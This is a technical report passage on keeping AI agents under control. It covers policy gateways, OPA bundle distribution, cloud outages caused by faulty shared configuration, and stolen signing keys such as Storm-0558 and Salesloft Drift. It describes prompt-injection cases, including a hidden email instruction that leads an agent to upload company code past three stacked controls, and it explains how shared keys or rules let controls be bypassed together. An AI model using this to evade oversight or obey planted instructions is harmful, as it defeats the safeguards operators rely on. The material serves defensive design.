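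AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (June 2026) announced that policies in AgentCore's gateway could use results from AWS's content filters. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a filter can return a score for the likelihood of a prompt attack, and a fixed rule then acts on the score. Although the rule is predictable, it depends on a score that isn't, so text that fools the filter also gets past that rule. The safest use is to let a score block an action but never permit one that the other rules would refuse.

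VeriWeave sends uncertain cases to people, which may create a lot of unnecessary work. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues asked two reviewers to judge 150 invented cases separately, based on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. VeriWeave never allowed an action that the reviewers would have stopped, but it referred to a person 30 of the 80 actions they would have allowed. Two ordinary policy engines performed identically, so the caution probably came from the policy rather than from VeriWeave itself.

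Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model, matched the reviewers in 146 of the 150 cases and also allowed nothing they would have stopped. On this evidence, a model can be the better judge of an honest request. The comparison did not test whether planted text could mislead Gemma, and that risk is the main reason for keeping a model out of the final decision.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams may bypass the system altogether if it refers too many harmless cases to people. To make each review easier, *Mandato* shows the proposed action beside the clause that triggered the request for approval.

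No judgement is necessary if the operator already knows what the agent should produce. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) covers agents that request digital signatures on files. Before the agent reads any outside text, the operator registers a hash of the approved file, using a tool the agent does not have. The system will then sign only that file. This gives strong protection against a misled agent but cannot help with a document the agent has yet to write.

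### When the control plane fails

Keeping the control plane away from the agent does not protect it from other attackers or from its own administrators' mistakes. He and Yu state that a compromised issuer or policy administrator defeats their guarantees. When they tested a deliberately permissive policy, the gateway correctly carried out a harmful action that the policy allowed. A stolen signing key would let an attacker issue valid grants. The threat model of Mohsenzadegan and colleagues excludes compromise of the governance service, its keys or its policy store.

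Tallam calls a compromise of the reasoning plane potentially catastrophic and relies on the audit record to reveal it. Because the same inputs always produce the same decision, an investigator can rerun past decisions and look for any that do not match the policy. This works only if the attacker cannot also falsify the record, so Tallam recommends protecting its integrity from outside the reasoning plane. Even then, the test would miss an attacker who changed the policy itself, because the decisions would match the new rules. To catch that, someone would have to review policy changes as carefully as decisions.

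If part of the control plane is unreachable, KedgeFlow fails closed. The gateway needs both the shared store and the service that supplies credentials to send new requests, and He and Yu accept the loss of availability in exchange for the protection. Recovery needs care because restoring an old backup could make used permissions valid again.

Tallam's design also fails closed by default, but a company can let low-risk actions go ahead before every enforcement plane has confirmed its part, and undo them if a plane later fails. That is reasonable for drafting a document but not for sending an email, which can't be undone.

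The sidecar design should cope better with an outage, since each sidecar can keep making decisions with the rules it already has. But a sidecar that loses contact with the control plane wouldn't receive an order to withdraw a permission, so it could keep allowing actions the company has since forbidden.

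## Policy bundles sent to many enforcement points

A sidecar or other control that checks actions locally needs its own copy of the rules. Companies often distribute these copies as policy bundles from a single source. This keeps the controls consistent, but a mistake in the bundle reaches every control that loads it.

### How Open Policy Agent distributes rules

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy decision point. It usually runs beside an application, which asks it whether to allow each request and then enforces the answer. Open Policy Agent's *Bundles* describes how a running copy of OPA receives new rules without a restart:

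1. An administrator packs the rules, and data such as lists of roles, into one compressed file. A manifest inside can give the version and state which part of OPA's rules and data the bundle controls.
2. If the company signs its bundles, a tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a signature file and signs the list with a private key.
3. Each copy of OPA asks a web server for the bundle at intervals, which are 10 to 20 seconds in the documentation's example. It sends an identifier for the version it already has, so the server can reply that nothing has changed. The server can also hold the request open until an update arrives or the request times out.
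4. OPA verifies the signature with a public key that the operator supplied out-of-band. It then confirms that the bundle contains exactly the listed files and that each file matches its hash.
5. If every check passes, OPA replaces the old rules and data, and the new rules apply immediately.

If the download fails, OPA keeps its existing bundle and retries later. It also keeps the existing bundle if a signature or hash check fails, and reports the failure in its status messages and error log.

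OPA activates unsigned bundles unless the operator has configured it to require signatures, so an operator who never sets up signing will see no error. If a signed bundle arrives and OPA has no configuration for verifying it, OPA rejects the bundle and reports an error.

Two other protections limit who can change the rules. By default, programs cannot use OPA's web interface to overwrite anything that came from a bundle. OPA's account on the storage server needs only download permission. If that account could also upload, an intruder at one enforcement point could change the rules for all of them.

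#### When no bundle has loaded

A newly started copy of OPA has no earlier bundle to fall back on. Operators can have OPA save each activated bundle to disk, so that it can start from the saved copy if it cannot reach the server. With neither the server nor a saved copy, OPA has no rules to evaluate and cannot give a decision. The application must then handle the missing decision, and if it blocks requests only when OPA explicitly refuses them, it will allow everything.

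OPA's documentation recommends that installations loading several bundles use a health check that includes the state of each bundle. The same check could keep a new server out of service until its first bundle has loaded.

OPA also accepts delta bundles, which contain only changes to data, such as one new address on a list. They save bandwidth, but OPA does not support signatures on them. It also does not save them to disk, so a restarted server may return to older data. A delta bundle with an empty list of changes erases all of OPA's data, although an administrator might expect it to do nothing.

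### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these files and that nobody has altered them since. It doesn't show that the rules are right. If an administrator signs a bundle containing a rule that is too broad, the bundle will pass the signature and hash checks on every machine. Someone who stole the signing key could also produce bundles that pass.

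The signature also does not prove that a bundle is current, because OPA ignores the signing time when verifying it. Operators need to catch mistaken rules by testing and reviewing them before signing, or by monitoring decisions after activation.

### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Two large outages show what can happen when many enforcement points load the same faulty update. Both affected general cloud services, not AI agent systems, and the companies distributed the updates through their own systems instead of OPA.

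Google's Service Control program checks requests to its cloud services, including whether the caller is authorised and within its quota. It runs separately in each region and reads policies from that region's database. Google copied policy changes between these databases almost instantly, so the regions were not fully independent.

Google's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to a quota check added on 29 May. Google released the code region by region, but the faulty part never ran during that release because no existing policy used it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. The code could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

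Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an emergency switch for the new check, and they used it to turn the check off everywhere within 40 minutes. Recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes in us-central1, one of the larger regions, because restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the policy database. Google (2025) reports that the incident lasted three hours in total and lists dozens of affected products, including Gmail, the company's identity and key-management services, and its Gemini models for cloud customers.

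The outage also took down the system Google uses to publish service updates, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google had not added error handling for the blank fields or put the new check behind a feature flag, which would have let engineers turn it on gradually. It froze changes to Service Control and promised to copy global data in stages, with time between stages to find faults. It also promised to put changes to critical programs behind flags and add random delays between retries.

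Another promised repair was to isolate Service Control's functions and make them fail open. Failing open makes sense for quotas, where the main harm is that some customers temporarily exceed their limits, but for authorisation it could admit callers who have no permission. Designers of agent controls might reasonably copy this repair for usage limits, but should not extend it to permission rules.

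### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. Every few minutes, it sends all its machines a file that a machine-learning model uses to recognise bots. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions duplicated entries in this file and doubled its size. The file then exceeded the 200-entry limit in Cloudflare's traffic software, which crashed instead of rejecting the file.

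Customers began to see errors at 11:28. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so machines could receive a good file and then a bad one five minutes later. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which led engineers to suspect an attack. They later stopped producing new files and distributed an earlier version. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected.

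When Cloudflare's traffic software failed, the newer of the two versions it was running returned errors. The older version kept working but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked many real people. A control can therefore make wrong decisions without appearing to stop, in which case neither a fail-open nor a fail-closed setting would take effect.

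Cloudflare had not checked the file as strictly as it would have checked a customer's input. It also sent configuration changes everywhere at once, although it released software gradually. After the outage, it promised stricter checks on its own files and more switches for turning features off. On 5 December, another change sent everywhere at once caused a 25-minute outage that affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) then set out a wider plan.

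In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished this work. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, and a monitoring system reverses them if it detects problems. A machine that receives an unreadable file keeps using the last good one, a behavior Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If it has no good copy, it fails open or closed depending on what engineers chose for that function, and bot detection fails open.

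Signatures would not have prevented either outage, because both updates came from the companies' own systems and arrived intact.

### Shared settings that stopped AI agents

In the closest case involving agents, a security policy applied by mistake stopped GitHub's Copilot coding agent on 2 February 2026. Microsoft runs a recurring job that disables anonymous access to storage accounts. Faulty targeting data led the job to restrict accounts that needed anonymous access because they held setup files for the virtual machines that run the coding agent. GitHub (2026) reports that these machines were unavailable in all regions from 18:35 to 22:20 UTC and that full recovery took longer.

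Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that the company had introduced the job region by region, but the fault in the targeting data spread the restrictions to every region. Engineers disabled the job and restored access to the accounts. The backlog of requests then overloaded an identity service in two regions, which did not recover until 06:05 the next day. A later timeline, *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2026), shows that monitoring detected failures in some regions at 18:29, almost three hours before anyone disabled the job.

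Two other errors affected Copilot more directly. On 15 September 2025, GitHub (2025) partly deployed a setting for a global rate limiter, which controls how many requests users can make. The setting was supposed to relax the limit for some users, but an unforeseen case made the limiter refuse every request. Most Copilot features were unavailable for 25 minutes, until GitHub reversed the change. On 17 June 2026, an invalid configuration removed most of Copilot's frontier chat models in all regions for 54 minutes. GitHub (2026) restored the old configuration and is working on gradual rollouts and automatic reversal.

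Outdated policies have also caused problems. IsDown's *Copilot Policy Propagation Delays* (2026) describes an incident that began on 9 February and lasted about 17 hours. Policy updates failed to reach some enterprise users, so models their companies had just enabled might not appear. The database behind GitHub's user settings became overloaded the same day. GitHub says these settings included model policies, and that each user's record had grown from a few bytes to kilobytes as models and controls were added. The overload may well have caused the delay.

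A rule can also become outdated when the system around it changes. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the IP addresses it uses to connect to GitHub. Pingoru's *Anthropic incident* (2026) reports that this could stop Claude Code's remote sessions for companies that allowed connections only from the old ones. Anthropic moved to restore the old addresses so that customers did not have to edit their rules.

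None of these incidents involved a bundle of permission rules for agents, and all of them blocked work rather than allowing forbidden actions. But companies reported them as service failures, and a rule that allows too much doesn't cause one, so these reports don't show how often shared rules have been too loose.

### One bundle behind three controls

Suppose a company places three controls on the assistant that reads email and edits code. A tool filter at the gateway limits which tools the assistant may use and whom it may contact. A network filter at the sandbox limits which sites the assistant's programs may reach. An approval rule in the harness specifies which actions need a person's consent.

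All three load the same bundle, which contains a list of trusted destinations. The filters let the assistant send files to any destination on the list, and the approval rule lets it do so without asking.

An administrator means to allow a supplier's folder on a file-sharing site but allows the whole site. A hidden instruction in an email then leads the model to upload the company's code to a stranger's folder there. Both filters allow the upload, and the approval prompt never appears. Each control works as designed, but one wrong line in the policy defeats all three, which makes this a common-cause failure.

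The table compares this error with a missing or stale bundle, on the assumption that the company treats a bundle as missing once it passes a certain age.

| State of the bundle | Controls fail open | Controls fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| A rule is too loose | The upload goes through | The upload goes through |
| A rule is too strict | The assistant cannot do permitted work | The assistant cannot do permitted work |
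| No bundle has ever loaded | Any tool and any site, with no prompts | No tools or network access |
| The bundle is stale but within the age limit | The old rules apply | The old rules apply |
| The bundle is past the age limit | Any tool and any site, with no prompts | No tools or network access |

The choice between failing open and failing closed matters only when a control has no usable rules. A control enforces a wrong rule in a valid bundle under either setting, so a company that has set every control to fail closed still needs to test its rules.

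When the bundle is missing, failing closed is usually better for an agent that can send data or run commands, because a coding job can generally wait and a file sent to a stranger can't be retrieved. For the approval rule, a third option is to require approval for every action, but this is practical only during a short outage.

Stale rules are a harder problem. Suppose the company learns on Tuesday that an intruder controls the supplier's account and removes the supplier from the list. A control that has been unable to download a bundle since Monday will still trust the supplier. OPA keeps using its last bundle until it activates a new one, so an operator who wants to limit a bundle's age has to add that limit. If the limit is short, a brief failure of the bundle server could stop every agent, but a longer limit keeps withdrawn permissions in use for longer.

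The three controls may also load Tuesday's bundle at slightly different times. Because either filter can block an upload, the supplier's removal takes effect as soon as one filter has the new list, while an added destination works only once both have it. During an ordinary update, stacked filters are therefore more likely to block a permitted upload than to allow a forbidden one.

### Ways to limit a bad update

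#### Staged rollout

A staged rollout sends a new bundle to a few enforcement points first and continues only if they remain healthy. It has to cover the data as well as the program that reads it. Google staged its code but not the policy record that triggered the fault, and Microsoft's regional stages failed to stop faulty data.

Error monitoring will also miss many of the mistakes that matter most for security, because nobody complains when a rule is too loose. Before a rollout, an operator could run the new rules on recent requests in a log-only mode, such as the one AWS offers, and have someone review the actions that the old rules blocked but the new ones would allow.

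The main drawback of a slow rollout is that it delays emergency fixes. Cloudflare's outage on 5 December began with a change meant to help protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. Sending the change everywhere at once caused the outage, but a slow rollout would have given attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

One compromise is to send changes that only tighten the rules by a fast route. A change could qualify by meeting the condition Fei and colleagues use for permission updates, that every action refused before the change must still be refused afterwards. A mistaken change could still stop every agent, much as GitHub's rate limiter stopped Copilot, but an outage is usually easier to reverse than a leak.

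Building a safer process also carries some risk. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change that automated a manual task, part of the same plan to make changes safer.

#### Last-known-good copies

Keeping the last working bundle lets agents keep running after a failed download or an unreadable update, and gives engineers a version to restore. This would probably have prevented most of the harm in the Cloudflare outage. The saved copy needs as much protection from the agent as any other settings file.

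"Good" here means only that the bundle loaded and caused no obvious trouble, so it may contain an overly permissive rule that nobody has noticed. Restoring an older version can also bring back permissions the company has since withdrawn. Engineers should compare the older version with the current one before restoring it, although this takes time during an outage.

#### Separate bundles for each control

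If each control had its own bundle, the administrator's mistake in the network filter's list would not affect the tool filter. OPA supports separate bundles by letting each one declare which part of the rules and data it controls.

The Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation recommends combining rules centrally whenever possible. A copy of OPA that loads several bundles may load them in any order, and conflicts between them can put it into an error state. Running a separate copy for each control avoids such conflicts but means more software to maintain.

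Separation also requires people to keep several lists consistent. If one program generates all of them from the same source, or an administrator pastes the same entry into each, the common-cause failure remains. Separation is most useful for the few rules that guard against the worst outcomes, such as sending confidential files outside the company.

#### Approval by two people

A second reviewer might notice that the new entry covers a whole file-sharing site. By June 2026, GitHub required two people to confirm when staff accessed production systems interactively or changed them through chat commands. OPA bundles can currently carry only one signature, so a company has to enforce a two-person rule before signing, and the enforcement points cannot verify that a second person approved the bundle.

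Two-person approval is less useful for updates that programs generate. Cloudflare's bot file is regenerated every few minutes, too often for anyone to review each version, and Google's preliminary report described the faulty policy change as an automated update. Automatic checks on size, blank fields and unexpected changes suit these updates better.

Reviews also take time, and a second person may be hard to reach at night. During Cloudflare's outages, its own access controls delayed engineers who needed to make repairs. The company has since created backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in April 2026.

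This kind of emergency access is another administrative channel, so agents should not be able to reach it and every use should trigger an alert. A company could let one person tighten the agents' rules in an emergency but still require two people to loosen them. Fixing an overly strict rule would then take longer, but a single hurried administrator could not remove the agents' limits.

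## Signing keys and access tokens shared by several controls

Giving each control its own policy bundle helps less if one key signs all the bundles. A component that receives a rule, an approval or a login over a network has to check who sent it, usually with a cryptographic key. Controls that look independent may therefore share a key or have their keys stored in the same place.

### What the keys do

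A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An agent system may rely on keys for five kinds of control:

- Identity tokens name the user, agent or program behind a request. An identity service signs them.
- Signed permissions authorise one particular action, as KedgeFlow's grants do.
- Signed policy lets enforcement points check that a bundle came from the right source before they load it.
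- Encrypted channels stop outsiders from reading or altering traffic between components. Each component proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key.
- Tamper-evident logs include in each entry a hash of the entry before it, so a change to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. The log service regularly signs the latest hash.

A verifier also needs a way to tell whether it can trust a public key. Companies often use a root key to sign a certificate for every other key. Each verifier then has to store only the root's public key, and administrators can add or replace the other keys without updating the verifiers. The drawback is that the verifiers will accept any key the root has certified.

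### Five controls that depend on one root key

Suppose the company that runs the assistant for email and code uses all five controls. Each control has its own private key and runs in a separate program, but one internal root key certifies all five keys. An attacker who obtained the root key could certify replacements for the five keys without stealing any of them.

| Control | What the check should establish | What the holder of the root key could do |
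|---|---|---|
| Identity tokens | The request comes from this agent or administrator | Issue tokens in anyone's name |
| Signed permissions | The control plane approved this action | Approve any action |
| Signed policy | The rules come from the company's administrators | Issue a bundle that allows everything |
| Encrypted channels | The program at the other end is the real gateway | Pose as the gateway, and read or change new traffic |
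| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered the entries | Rewrite the entries and sign the new version |

The attacker would still need a way to deliver the forgeries, such as access to the company's network. Traffic recorded before the theft would probably stay secret, because the two ends of a modern encrypted connection usually agree on a new key for each session and then discard it.

Keeping the root key offline does not solve the problem if one secrets store holds all five working keys. Anyone who could read the store could make the same forgeries with the real keys, and there would be no unfamiliar certificate by which to detect them. The store might also contain the assistant's mail password and the company's keys for its model providers, which an attacker could not get from the root key alone. LiteLLM's master key gave access to a similar collection of credentials.

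The log is the easiest of the five to protect. If an outside auditor keeps copies of the signed hashes, a rewritten log will not match them, whichever key was used to sign it. Without those copies, the company could not trust its record of what the attacker did.

### Storm-0558: a consumer key that opened business email

In May and June 2023, an espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes the group as affiliated with China. The group also got into 503 related personal accounts. Its victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

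Two faults together gave the key this reach. The first was that the key remained active after March 2021, when Microsoft had planned to retire it. Microsoft had created it in 2016 for consumer accounts. The company replaced consumer keys by hand, and stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

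The second fault was in how Microsoft checked tokens. Business accounts had their own signing keys, and a consumer key should not have worked for them. But customers had asked for a single place to look up active keys, so Microsoft published a list that covered both systems. Microsoft did not adequately update its token-checking software to distinguish between the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, its business email service, therefore accepted tokens the group had forged with the consumer key. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key gave full access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

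On paper, Microsoft had separated the keys by purpose. The separation failed because the verifier did not check which purpose a key was for.

Forged tokens with a valid signature look much like ordinary logins. The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion when it detected unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, a rule the department had written to analyse a log of mailbox access set off several alerts. Microsoft offered that log only with a more expensive licence.

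Between 24 June and 3 July, Microsoft revoked the key, cleared stored data derived from it, fixed the check and replaced other signing keys. It issued the new keys from its business infrastructure, which it considered safer.

Microsoft never established how or when the group got the key. Its 46 hypotheses ranged from an insider to a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023, it announced that the key had most probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but did not correct the announcement until March 2024. When the review ended, it was also still unclear whether the group had taken other keys.

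The Cyber Safety Review Board considers an unexplained theft far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot tell whether it has closed the route the thief used. It recommends that cloud providers log all access to their private keys and keep those logs for at least two years after each key expires.

### Salesloft Drift: many tokens in one company's care

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It can connect to a company's other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support cases. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held its customers' OAuth tokens for these connections.

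*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin et al., 2025) reports that a thief used these tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google, where the researchers work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. On 9 August, the thief also used tokens for Drift's email feature to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

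Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* traces the theft to March 2025, when the intruder gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account and began downloading code. The intruder later entered Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either. The closing summary of the investigation by Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, adds that the intruder used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens, but does not explain how the intruder got them.

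Storm-0558 stole one key that worked for many customers. Drift's customers each had separate tokens, but one company stored them all, so a single breach could still expose many customers. Salesforce would accept a token from anyone who presented it, unless the customer had added another check.

#### What happened at two of the customers

Cloudflare (2025) found that the thief had access to its Salesforce system from 12 to 17 August and copied the text of its support cases on the last day, in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted passwords or keys into those cases while asking for help, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens there. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious use of them. Larsen and colleagues believe that the thief was mainly looking for credentials like these. Support cases are ordinary data, but a working key in one can give a thief access to an administrative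 channel in another system.

The thief also tried a stolen Drift token on Okta, a company that sells login systems. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the attempt failed because Okta had set Salesforce to accept connections only from approved network addresses, a check that does not depend on the token. Okta would like to use the same restriction everywhere, but many online services do not offer it.

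#### Cancelling the tokens

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens for Salesforce on 20 August. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was a victim. It began replacing the tokens in its support cases on 26 August, so the thief had at least nine days to try those tokens.

Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. The company replaced the central keys behind Drift's OAuth connections, which invalidated all the affected tokens at once. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with their own keys had to cancel those keys themselves.

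An access token can keep working after a customer leaves a vendor if nobody cancels it. Trend Micro points out that the victims included SpyCloud, a former Salesloft customer, which suggests that its token was not cancelled when the contract ended. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that from late October 2025 attackers also used tokens taken from another vendor, Gainsight, against an undisclosed number of Salesforce customers.

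### When controls share an algorithm

Five controls with separate keys in separate stores may still all use the same signature algorithm. If someone found a practical way to work out that algorithm's private keys from the public ones, all five would fail without anyone stealing a key.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and fixing one company's code would not remove them. The companies say the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

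The statement does not name the affected algorithms, the methods or the exact dates of discovery. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedule, and to finish moving critical systems sooner.

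Operators therefore cannot tell from the statement whether their agents' signatures, their encryption or neither is at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who warned about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" after receiving a briefing. Those two families cover most signatures now in use. His warning is a sensible basis for planning, but it does not show that anyone can forge such signatures today. British officials have also confirmed the discovery and said that there is no immediate threat.

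An attacker who broke a signature algorithm could forge an agent's permissions and policies from then on, but a company could stop this by making its verifiers reject the algorithm. If the attacker instead broke the method of agreeing on encryption keys, they could read traffic recorded years earlier, and no later repair would make it secret again. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December that adversaries already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Those collections could include prompts, replies and passwords that pass between an agent and its gateway.

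Newer algorithms can have weaknesses too. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The finding did not affect any system in use, but it is a good reason to avoid relying on a single new algorithm that is as hard to replace as the old ones.

### Ways to reduce shared dependencies

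Each remedy below removes one thing that several controls may share and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Shared dependency it removes | Shared dependency it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate key for each purpose | One working key behind several controls | The root key, the secrets store and the code that checks keys |
| Short-lived workload identities | Long-lived passwords and keys in one store | The service that issues identities, and its root key |
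| Hardware-held keys | A store from which an intruder can copy keys | The programs that may request signatures |
| Signatures that need several holders | One person or machine with the whole key | The process that tells the holders what to sign |
| Rehearsed rotation | Long reliance on one old key | The system that distributes new keys |
| Replaceable algorithms | One piece of mathematics behind every key | The cryptographic software, and the setting that selects the algorithm |

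#### Separate keys and records of tokens

In the five-control example, separate working keys limit the damage if an intruder steals only one. The company could limit it further by using one root for identities and channels and another for policy and permissions. A thief with the first root could then pose as an administrator but could not sign a new policy. This works only if the policy service requires more than an administrator's identity before it signs.

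Keys can also be separate for each customer. The Cyber Safety Review Board cites Oracle's cloud, where every customer has its own key pair for signing requests. The theft of one key would then expose only one customer.

The Storm-0558 case shows that the verifiers have to enforce the separation. The Board wants each provider to use the same software library for these checks across all its services, because Microsoft's use of various libraries slowed and complicated the repair. A common library makes the checks consistent, but a fault in it would affect every service, so it needs especially careful testing.

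Google also reduced its reliance on signatures. Wherever possible, it records each token in a database when issuing it and later checks that the token is there. A thief with the signing key could produce a valid signature but not a matching record. Many services then share Google's database, and the method does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

#### Short-lived workload identities

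SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving programs identities. It calls a program with a particular job a workload. According to SPIFFE, a workload obtains its identity as follows:

1. The workload asks a local service for its identity. It needs no password for this, because the service can recognise the running program through the operating system.
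2. The service returns a private key, a short-lived certificate with the workload's name, and the root certificates for checking other workloads.
3. The workload uses its certificate to prove its identity when it connects to another program.
4. Before the certificate expires, the workload obtains a new key and certificate automatically.

Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* applies this to agents. In its demonstration, the certificates last one hour and identify the services at each end of a connection. Signed tokens name the user and the agent on whose behalf a service is calling, so a gateway can distinguish an agent acting for one employee from the same agent acting for another.

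A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works, but even a one-hour lifetime would have left enough time for the export at Cloudflare, which took three minutes. A short lifetime also helps little if the thief can renew the credential. Drift's store held refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

Binding a token to one client addresses this more directly. Okta describes a method called DPoP, in which the client must prove with each request that it holds a particular private key. A copied token is useless without that key, but a thief who took both from the same store could use them.

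Every identity in a SPIFFE trust domain (an area under one issuing authority) depends on that domain's keys. SPIFFE advises against sharing a root key between domains, such as a test environment and the live one. If they do share a root key, a program that checks the signature but not the domain's name could accept a test identity in the live system. Much the same mistake allowed access to business email with a consumer key.

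#### Keys in hardware

A hardware security module signs messages without releasing the private key. An intruder who takes over the program that uses the module can request signatures until the intrusion ends, but cannot copy the key. If Microsoft's consumer key had been impossible to export, Storm-0558 could not have forged tokens on its own machines.

The module does not check the content of what it signs, so a compromised policy service could get it to sign a harmful bundle, as happened when LiteLLM's release pipeline signed a malicious version. The Cyber Safety Review Board also accepts that traditional modules may not be able to support the largest services. It considers the core idea to be storing keys in isolation and releasing them as rarely as possible.

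#### Signatures that need several holders

A threshold signature scheme divides a private key among n holders so that any t of them can sign, but fewer than t cannot. For two holders out of three, the basic idea needs only a straight line. Let the private key be k, choose a random number a, and define

f(x) = k + ax.

The three holders receive f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two of these values determine the line, and therefore k = f(0). A holder with only one value learns nothing about k, because for every possible k there is a line that fits that value. Real schemes do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, which means they keep only the remainder after dividing by that prime.

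In a threshold signature, each holder uses a share of the key to compute part of the signature, and the parts combine into a complete signature without the key being reassembled. If the shares are created in a suitable way, the whole key never exists on any machine.

A signature made with shares of a split signing key can look like an ordinary signature, so it would fit within Open Policy Agent's limit of one signature per bundle. If two people each held a share, a valid signature would show that both shares had been used.

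A signature made with two key shares would not show that both holders had read the bundle. If an automated pipeline holds both shares, or one stolen login gives access to both, the arrangement has a single point of failure again. The holders need separate accounts and storage, and each should view the content independently before signing. Splitting the key suits policy changes and root certificates, but it would be too slow for an identity service that signs thousands of tokens an hour unless machines held the shares.

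#### Rehearsed rotation

Rotation means replacing a key and then withdrawing the old one. Companies put it off because it can cause outages. Microsoft stopped rotating keys manually after the process was linked to an outage, and a seven-year-old key was still valid when Storm-0558 used it. Frequent automatic rotation makes the process routine, and practicing rotation on a live system can reveal a forgotten program that still needs the old key.

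A planned rotation can avoid an interruption by letting the old and new keys overlap. In an example from SPIFFE, the administrators publish a new root certificate on 15 February, before the old one expires on 1 April. Verifiers accept both in the meantime, and the administrators later remove the old one.

Replacing a stolen key is harder than a planned rotation, because an overlap between the old and new keys would leave the stolen one working. Even after the operator removes the stolen key from the list of trusted keys, each verifier accepts it until it next fetches the list. The suggested interval in SPIFFE's example is 28 days, so a verifier could trust a stolen key for up to four weeks after its removal. When the list gives no interval, SPIFFE recommends a short one, such as five minutes. An operator who rehearses only planned rotations might never notice this delay.

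Access tokens need the same practice. Since the Drift theft, Cloudflare has rotated secrets every week for services connected to its Salesforce system. Rotation does not prevent theft, and an intruder who is still inside the secrets store will get the new keys too. Where possible, investigators should close the intruder's route before rotating the keys. LiteLLM removed an exposed file but made the mistake of leaving the key in it active for months.

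#### Algorithms that a company can replace

A system is crypto-agile if its operators can change its cryptographic algorithms without rebuilding it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA called for crypto-agility on 2 December, ahead of a 1 January deadline in the agency's rules for national security systems.

Cryptographic agility in an agent system starts with an inventory of every place that checks a signature or sets up an encrypted channel, including tools and gateways from outside vendors. Each signed item should include the name of its algorithm, and each verifier should have its own list of acceptable algorithms. Without that list, a forger could label a message with an algorithm that is easy to break. The list is part of the control plane, so agents should not be able to edit it.

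While changing signature algorithms, the company will probably have to support the old and new ones together. If verifiers accept either one, an attacker only has to break the weaker algorithm, so security does not improve until the company turns the old one off. Requiring a signature from each algorithm is safer because a forger would have to break both. However, this makes messages larger and checks slower, and a verifier that does not yet support the new algorithm will reject every message. These drawbacks are easy to justify for policy bundles and root certificates because they change rarely.

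## Measuring whether stacked controls fail independently

Companies stack controls because they expect one to catch what another misses. If two controls each miss one harmful action in ten, and their misses are independent, both should miss the same action once in a hundred. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always failed under the same conditions, they would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

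### The beta-factor model

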